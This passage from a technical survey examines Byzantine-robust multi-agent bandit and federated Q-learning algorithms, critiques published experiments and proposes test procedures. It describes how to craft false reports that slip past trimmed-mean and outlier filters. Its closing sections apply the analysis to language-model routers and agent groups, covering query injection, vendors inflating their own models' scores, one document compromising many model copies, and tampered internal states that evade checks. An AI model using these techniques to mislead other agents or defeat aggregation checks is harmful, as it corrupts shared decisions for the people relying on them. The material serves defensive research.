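Arithmetic predicts this change. Under the milder attack, the average report for the best arm is about 0.95(1 − α) + 0.05α, and the best of the bad arms has a mean of 0.75. The two are equal at α = 0.22. Under the harsher attack, the false reports also raise the bad arm's average, and the two are equal at α = 0.18. A test at 20% alone could therefore make plain averaging look safe or useless, depending on the attack.

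In both tests each group contained one client, so the median of means was an ordinary median. A third test, with 10% Byzantine clients, compared three formulas for choosing the number of groups. The formulas required 123, 193 and 362 clients, and total regret was higher for those that required more. These tests show that the robust algorithm can withstand these attacks, but none includes a client working alone, so they don't show that clients gain by joining.

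Zhu and colleagues compared agents running Resilient Decentralized UCB with solo agents running standard UCB. The four arms had means of 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3, and the Byzantine agents reported 0.4 for the best arm and 0.5 for the second-best. Over 10,000 rounds on fixed networks, the agents running Resilient Decentralized UCB had less regret than the solo agents.

This run is too short to test the theory. For these arms, the guaranteed limit on the reward lost by an agent learning alone is about 2,600 units, but even an agent that always pulled the worst arm would lose only 2,000.

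The comparison also mixes two effects, because cooperating agents use both other agents' data and a narrower confidence radius. With two surviving reports, the radius is about two-thirds of the solo radius. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues found that shrinking the radius to about a third of its size always reduced regret, although they have no proof for that version. A solo agent with an equally narrow radius might also do better than standard UCB, so a fair comparison needs to include one.

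When links changed from round to round, cooperating agents sometimes did worse than solo agents, which Zhu and colleagues call a possible gap between theory and practice. Their theorem guarantees an improvement if there is any positive probability that every agent has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, but this probability can be tiny. With ten agents, f = 2 and each link active half the time, it is about 3 in 100 billion per round.

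### Why DeMABAR did no better than solo agents

Hu and colleagues ran DeMABAR for 50,000 rounds on a small network in which each honest agent had at most one Byzantine neighbour. In one attack, the Byzantine agents inverted the means, reporting 0.1 for an arm with a mean of 0.9, and exaggerated their pull counts. In the other, they added a random bias between 0 and 1 to each arm's average. DeMABAR did better than Resilient Decentralized UCB, but IND-FTRL, which each agent runs alone, did about as well as DeMABAR. Hu and colleagues suggest that IND-FTRL kept up because Byzantine agents cannot affect an agent that works alone, and that the network may have been too small to show the benefit of cooperation.

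Another possible explanation is that the rewards had little noise. They were normally distributed with a standard deviation of only 0.01, around means drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.9. With ten arms, the average gap between the best two is 0.073, about seven times that standard deviation. An agent that pulled each arm once and then kept to the one with the highest reward would find the best arm about 93% of the time. Its mistakes would add little regret, because the arm it chose would nearly always be almost as good as the best. If it pulled each arm three times first, its expected regret over the whole run would be about 20 units.

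Cooperation could therefore reduce a well-designed solo agent's regret by at most about 20 units. DeMABAR's schedule adds far more than that. In the first three epochs, the cap on pulls makes agents pull all arms about equally often, whatever they observe. With a neighbourhood of ten, α = 1/3 and the smaller λ from the simulations, these epochs last about 5,300 rounds and add about 1,700 units to each agent's regret. A neighbourhood of 100 would reduce this to about 220 units, still more than ten times the regret of the simple solo method. IND-FTRL doesn't take advantage of the low noise either, so the published comparison probably makes working alone look worse than it has to be.

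Dividing by planned pulls also makes DeMABAR's reports much noisier than these rewards. In the first epoch, an agent plans about 25 pulls of each arm, so for an arm with a mean of 0.8, the agent's report has a standard deviation of about 0.15, compared with 0.002 for an ordinary average.

If the rewards were clicks instead, their standard deviation would be up to 0.5, and an agent would need up to 2,500 times as many pulls to tell the same arms apart. Such a test would show much more clearly whether sharing helps.

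The attacks were also easy to withstand. Inverting the means lowers the reports for the best and second-best arms by similar amounts, so it does little to change their order. To cause regret, an attacker should lower the reports for the best arm and raise those for the second-best, as in Zhu and colleagues' test.

In separate tests with poisoned rewards, DeMABAR clearly beat all the baselines, including the solo ones. The attacker had a budget of 1,500 to 4,000 when it could reach all agents, and 6,000 to 16,000 when it could reach three of ten. According to the published description, the attacker changed a good arm's reward to 0 whenever that reward was 1. But with means of at most 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a reward of 1 would be at least ten standard deviations above the mean and practically never occur. Resilient Decentralized UCB still had nearly linear regret, so the program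 presumably used a different rule, and anyone repeating the test would need the code.

### A test procedure

These examples suggest the following procedure.

1. **Make the problem hard enough.** Use rewards as noisy as the real ones and try several gaps, including some near √(K/T), where learning is hardest. For ten arms and 50,000 rounds, this is 0.014. A solo agent should need a substantial part of the run to find the best arm.
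2. **Include three baselines.** Run solo agents, the same group with no Byzantine members, and an oracle that ignores all Byzantine agents. Tune the solo algorithm as carefully as the cooperative one.
3. **Raise α past the limit.** If the design assumes at most 20% Byzantine agents, test every few percentage points from 0 to 50%, while the algorithm still assumes 20%. This shows whether regret rises gradually or the group suddenly fails.
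4. **Change the size and shape of the network.** Try 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, and place several Byzantine agents around one honest agent. The average number of neighbours is not enough to describe a network. Zhu and colleagues found very different regret on two changing networks where agents had 4.5 neighbours on average, and only one of the two always met their 3f + 1 condition.
5. **Use the settings that will be deployed.** If they differ from those in the proof, test both versions where possible. With the λ from its proof, DeMABAR's first epoch in a neighbourhood of ten would take about 21,000 of the 50,000 rounds, and the second would not finish.
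6. **Report the worst honest agent.** Suppose one of 25 agents always pulls an arm with a gap of 0.1. It loses 10,000 units over 100,000 rounds, but this raises the group's average by only 400.
7. **Do enough runs to find rare failures.** If no run out of 50 fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Demirel and colleagues set the chance of failure at 0.1%. Confirming that would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, and they did 100.

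### Choosing the attacks

The most damaging lie depends on the aggregation rule. Zhu and colleagues tested a recommender system with ten advertising firms and 20 kinds of advertisement, and gave the Byzantine firms full knowledge of the system. Each Byzantine firm reported the second-lowest average among the receiver's neighbours for the best arm, which is just inside the trimming range when f = 1, and the second-highest for other arms. They say this does the greatest possible damage, but reporting an extreme value does more.

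Suppose the honest reports are 0.53, 0.56, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.67, and the agent drops the lowest and highest reports it receives. Adding a false report of 0.56 gives a trimmed mean of 0.593. Adding a false report of 0 instead gives 0.588, which is further from the honest average of 0.60. Lowering a report can never raise a trimmed mean or a median, so an extremely low report pulls the estimate down at least as far as a moderately low one.

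A designer should still test false reports that fall within the trimming range, because many systems also react to outliers. MultiKrum discards extreme reports but can keep moderate ones. A system that expels suspicious agents would soon remove one that always reported 0. Against such systems, each Byzantine agent can run the honest algorithm on invented rewards in which the second-best arm is slightly better than the best arm. Its averages, pull counts and timing then look plausible.

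Byzantine agents should also behave well at first in some tests. They can start lying just before the server permanently eliminates an arm, or after they have earned a good reputation. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* includes a related attack in which the Byzantine agents recommend the second-best arm until the honest agent finds the best one, and then recommend bad arms in the hope that the honest agent will drop the best one.

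Simulations should test Byzantine agents that overstate their pull counts and ones that understate them. In the recommender test, the Byzantine firms claimed slightly more pulls than the receiver had made, so that their reports passed the check on counts. In other tests, Byzantine agents should claim zero pulls. Without a server, they should also send different numbers to different neighbours.

### Reading the regret curve

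In a successful run with fixed gaps, regret rises quickly at first and then levels off. A curve can depart from this in several ways:

| Regret curve | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A straight line to the end | The agents have settled on a worse arm. The slope is that arm's gap. |
| Almost the same as the solo curve | The filter rejects most reports, or there are too few neighbours. |
| Above the solo curve at first, then parallel to it | The agents explored too long or believed early lies, but recovered. |
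| Flat, then suddenly steep | The agents have dropped the best arm, or the attackers had been waiting. |
| A slow, steady rise in the average, with a wide spread between runs | A few runs have failed completely. |
| Low for the average agent, straight for the worst | Byzantine neighbours have misled one honest agent. |

In Vial and colleagues' experiments, GosInE's regret rose suddenly under the stronger attack. Honest agents dropped the best arm after about 60,000 rounds on the synthetic data and 40,000 on the film ratings, probably because they had pulled the recommended arms so little that UCB favoured those arms in the next phase. A test that stopped at 30,000 rounds would have missed the rise.

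An average can also make complete failure look like slow learning. If five runs in 50 settle on an arm with a gap of 0.1, the average curve rises by only 0.01 per round. Plotting every run separately makes the failures obvious.

For algorithms that run in epochs, comparing regret from one epoch to the next is more informative. Suppose each epoch is four times as long as the last. If regret per epoch also grows fourfold, the agents are not improving. If it doubles, total regret grows like √T.

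A regret curve can also stay flat while losses accumulate if the measure of regret ignores small gaps. In Demirel and colleagues' second test, a client that always pulled the arm with a mean of 0.8 would have lost 15,000 units without raising the curve.

### What simulation cannot show

A simulation measures only the damage from the attacks tested, and a better attack may cause more. There are too many possible attacks to test them all. In the test by Vial and colleagues with ten Byzantine agents and 100 arms, GosInE agents ask the Byzantine agents for advice about 2,300 times in total. Each answer can be any of the 100 arms, so there are about 100^2,300 possible sequences of answers. Covering every attack requires a proof, which holds only under its assumptions.

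Simulations can still expose a faulty proof, because regret above the claimed upper bound means that either the bound or the program is wrong. But they must include the cases where the error matters. The error in DeMABAR's proof matters only in large neighbourhoods, so simulating a network of ten agents would not reveal it.

None of these five papers reports a test in a deployed system. Vial and colleagues come closest, comparing their algorithm's blocking with the rules of large websites. Stack Exchange suggests suspensions of 7, 30 and 365 days for successive violations, and Wikipedia blocks persistent offenders for longer. These penalties depend on a user's past violations, whereas the length of a block in the algorithm depends only on when the bad advice came. Vial and colleagues do not analyse data from either site.

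## Using the methods in tasks with states and among AI agents

In a bandit problem, pulling an arm does not change which rewards are available next. Reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which actions affect later options, as when a delivery robot turns into a blocked street and has worse options at its next step. At every step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends on the action and on chance.

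Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table with a value for every pair of state and action. The value is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with rewards multiplied by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. An action's value is therefore its reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Because the agent computes entries from other entries, a false value for one state also distorts the values of every state that leads to it, whereas false reports about one arm of a bandit without features distort only that arm's estimate. If false reports shift every update by 0.01 in the same direction, the error in the table grows to 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 1 for γ = 0.99.

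### Federated Q-learning with Byzantine agents

Two papers from autumn 2026 carry the server-based approach over to Q-learning. In the first, Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, assume that all agents face the same task and report to an honest server. A fraction α of the agents are Byzantine. The algorithm, Robust Fed-Q, repeats these steps:

1. The server sends its current table to all agents.
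2. For a long epoch, each agent samples what follows each action in each state. For every pair, it averages the reward plus γ times the table's value for the best next action. It does not change the table.
3. The agent sends these averages to the server.
4. The server takes a median of means for each pair and moves its table part of the way towards the results.

In most federated Q-learning, agents update their own tables many times before they report. The tables drift apart, which makes Byzantine agents harder to detect. If agents instead keep the table fixed for an epoch and report averages over it, honest reports are closer together, just as they are when agents average repeated pulls of an arm.

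Robust Fed-Q needs something like a simulator, because agents must sample every state-action pair at every step. The second paper, *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), drops this requirement. In Robust Async-Fed-Q, each agent moves through the states and observes one pair per step. Let λ be the share of steps an agent spends on the pair it visits least.

| | Robust Fed-Q | Robust Async-Fed-Q |
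|---|---|---|
| Server's rule | Median of means | Trimmed mean |
| Largest error in the table | 1/√(MT) + √α/√T | 1/√(λMT) + α/√(λT) |
| Reports per agent | Order log(MT)/(1 − γ) | Order log(MT)/(1 − γ) |

The error bounds leave out logarithmic factors and a factor of 1/(1 − γ)^(5/2). For 100 agents taking a million steps each, with γ = 0.9, the number of reports is about 184, up to a constant factor.

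As in the bandit setting, adding agents shrinks the first error term but not the second, which falls only as each agent collects more data. With the trimmed mean, the two terms are equal at about 1/α² agents, again as in a bandit. The median of means makes them equal at 1/α agents, so if 1% of agents are Byzantine, groups much larger than 100 bring little further benefit.

Maity and Mitra also prove that an error of order α/√T is unavoidable. They reduce the task to estimating the mean reward of one action in one state, then construct two indistinguishable worlds like those used to show that the α√T term is unavoidable. They describe their upper and lower bounds as nearly matching, which is true for α and T. However, the lower bound depends on γ only through 1/(1 − γ), which leaves a 32-fold gap at γ = 0.9. The lower bound also lacks λ, which widens the gap by another factor of 32 when there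 are 1,000 equally frequent pairs.

Both papers measure the accuracy of the final table. The agents explore by fixed rules, and the theorems do not include the reward lost during exploration. So although the α/√T term corresponds to the extra regret that Byzantine agents cause in bandits, it is not a regret bound.

### What the proofs and tests cover

The guarantee for Robust Fed-Q requires α below 1/16 and many agents. With ten states, five actions, 25,000 steps, a 5% chance of failure and α = 0.01, it requires about 1,550 agents. Maity and Mitra's simulation uses a task of this size but at most 1,000 agents, with α = 0.1, which is above the limit. With these values, their formula gives more groups than there are agents, so the simulation must have used a different number of groups. The simulation therefore doesn't test the theorem, but it supports the general idea, since the robust version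 converged near the true values while plain averaging did not.

The tests of Robust Async-Fed-Q are more extensive. Two Byzantine agents out of 2,000 were enough to make plain averaging useless. Four attacks on the robust version gave almost the same error, but only five agents were Byzantine. According to the bound, false reports at that α add much less error than the ordinary statistical error, so the test can't show which attack is worst.

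An agent's successive steps are not independent, so the proof uses only every τ-th step. This subsampling is better left out of a real system. In a test with six states, the formula for τ gave 140. Agents that followed it kept 60 of their 8,400 steps and ended with an error of 4.98, compared with 0.02 for agents that used every step.

Some agents may be unable to reach some states. The server then combines reports for a state-action pair only from agents that can reach it, and at most a fraction α of those agents may be Byzantine. As with the robots searching for a chemical leak, this limit can be exceeded even when the fraction of Byzantine agents in the whole group is low.

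Chen and colleagues had earlier built a method for learning values on their Weighted-Clique rule, while others had agents train a shared policy directly. One of the shared-policy methods, FedPG-BR, checks the size and direction of each agent's update, but *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) presents an attack that gets past it. The paper's defence trains a separate policy in each of several groups of agents and chooses each action by a vote among the policies. To withstand ten Byzantine agents among 100, it needs at least 21 groups, so each policy learns from only about five agents.

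### Teammates that change the action itself

In federated Q-learning, Byzantine agents can only send false messages. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* considers a controller that plans an action for every member of a team. Byzantine members see the plan and secretly replace their own actions. The controller observes the reward and the next state but not who deviated or how. Filtering messages doesn't help here because the Byzantine members do damage through their actions.

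Suppose robot 2 in a team of two is Byzantine. It has always braked, whatever its instructions, and when it brakes, robot 1 can safely go left or right. If robot 2 accelerated, one of those directions would cause a crash. The controller can't tell which one from the records, so it may keep choosing the dangerous direction while earning the full reward every time.

This is why the paper splits the security loss into two parts. The first is the difference between the best reward the team could guarantee and the reward it received. The second is how much worse the team's policy would have done against the worst possible attack. The proposed algorithm limits only the first part. Over N episodes of L steps, with S states and A joint actions, it keeps that part to order L²S√(AN), up to logarithmic factors. It doesn't need to know which agents are Byzantine or how many.

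However, the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million. Even for two agents with two actions each, ten states and ten steps, the constants in the theorem make the bound meaningful only after about 84 billion episodes. The algorithm also relies on a planning step, and the paper gives no efficient method for it.

### Language-model routers as bandits

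A router sends each request to one of several language models that differ in price and ability. The models are the bandit's arms. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a production router that treats the choice as a contextual bandit problem, with a reward that combines quality, cost and operational penalties. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) studies a single router that can obtain feedback on only a small share of its requests.

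Several routers could pool their experience. In *Federate the Router* (2026), clients jointly train a router that does better than one trained on a single client's data. But the method uses stored evaluations instead of live feedback and has no defence against false reports. There seems to be no work yet on several routers that learn as bandits when some of them send false reports. The risk is real, since *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that an attacker could bias a router's retraining by injecting queries. A company that sells a model could also join a pool and report inflated success rates for its own product.

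Routers would suit medians and trimmed means, because their reports can be plain numbers, such as the share of answers that users accepted. But a bandit guarantee would apply to them, or to any other group of AI agents, only under these conditions:

1. An option must have the same mean reward for every honest agent, or differ in a way the designer can bound. This often fails for routers. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the fact that users prefer different models.
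2. Honest agents' errors must be independent, so that they cancel out in a large group.
3. The designer must know an upper limit on α that stays valid. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) considers a fixed, known number of Byzantine agents unrealistic, because a malicious prompt can spread from one agent to the next.
4. Mean rewards must stay constant. A provider that updates a model under the same name changes the arm.

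Changes in the group's membership can also break the last condition. In *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems*, Xu (2026) studies honest agents that have different rewards and can join or leave. The arm that is best on average can change as agents come and go, even if each agent's rewards stay the same. Xu mentions groups of language-model agents as a possible extension.

### Copies of one model share mistakes

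Independent errors are hard to get when the agents are copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 open models 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates, and collected 2.5 million answers. For a typical model, about 91% of the variance in its errors was common to all its answers to the same question, so answers from thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Teams of thirty reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, while independent answers that were correct on average would have reduced it by at least 74%. At the correlation found between different models, thirty answers would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

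A robust aggregation rule can't remove a shared error. If every report is too high by 2, the mean, median and trimmed mean are all too high by 2. Three rounds of debate reduced disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so close agreement among copies is weak evidence that they are right.

These models were fairly small, but better ones may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, were more likely to give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Choosing varied models helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts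 Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but by at most 4.3 per 100 questions.

How much this matters for a bandit depends on where the rewards come from. If 100 copies of a model show advertisements and count clicks, the click counts can be independent even if the copies share mistakes. But if the copies judge the results themselves, a shared mistake can change which option they choose. For example, if they choose between two tools that solve 60% and 50% of tasks, and the model mistakes 30% of the second tool's failures for successes, all 100 copies will report about 65% for the worse tool. The group will settle on that tool even though no agent is Byzantine, and more agents or more rounds won't correct the choice. The error acts like corrupted rewards, and an agent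 can't avoid it by relying on its own data.

An attacker can also compromise many copies of a model at once. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10% chance of being compromised, so the average α is 0.1. If the compromises are independent, a Byzantine majority almost never occurs. But if the agents are copies that one malicious document can take over together, all 100 are Byzantine 10% of the time. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) therefore accounts for measured correlations when it selects a group of models to check a decision, and requires the group to include different kinds of model.

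### Agents that exchange answers or internal states

Language-model agents often share written answers, which have no median. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. The agent discards up to f of those that score below its own answer, then revises its answer using the rest. An earlier method relied on the confidence that senders reported, which a Byzantine agent can exaggerate.

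Lee and colleagues tested both methods on 100 mathematics problems, with four strong agents, two weak ones and one Byzantine agent. When all the agents were connected, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50% under the earlier method, but only to 78% under the new one. The weak agents improved from 26% to 34%. On two sparser networks, the strong agents gained three points on one and lost four on the other. The filter prevented most of the harm, but a strong agent would have done about as well alone.

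A bandit agent can test a recommended arm by pulling it. Here the receiver can rely only on its own judgement, so it can give a high score to a mistake it shares with the sender and accept it.

Filtering is harder still when agents have different information. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) gave each of several specialists part of the evidence for a question. Each specialist sent a coordinator a short statement and its internal state, the numbers a model stores while it reads. The coordinator answered 22 of 65 questions correctly, compared with 15 when specialists sent only text, though this difference could be due to chance.

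A rule that discards the report furthest from the rest could remove the one the group needs most. An honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw evidence the others did not, much like an honest client with unusual rewards. In a related test, removing one essential specialist turned 10 of 21 correct answers into wrong ones.

The internal states were also easy to abuse. Multiplying part of one specialist's state by eight reduced correct answers to zero, while the specialist's written statement still looked plausible. A filter on the size of the numbers can catch this attack, but it missed another attack that kept the numbers at their usual size and cut correct answers from 21 to 5. Cryptographic codes detected all 295 states altered in transit, but a Byzantine specialist can attach a valid code to a false state of its own.

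Agents that have to negotiate a common answer may not reach one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of small language models to agree on any one of the numbers they started with. Without any Byzantine agents, they succeeded in 41.6% of runs. For the better of the two models, merely mentioning that Byzantine agents might be present reduced success from 75.4% to 59.1%. When Byzantine agents were present, groups mostly ran out of time and rarely agreed on an invalid number. If the agents' reports are numbers, a designer can avoid negotiation by having an ordinary program compute the median.
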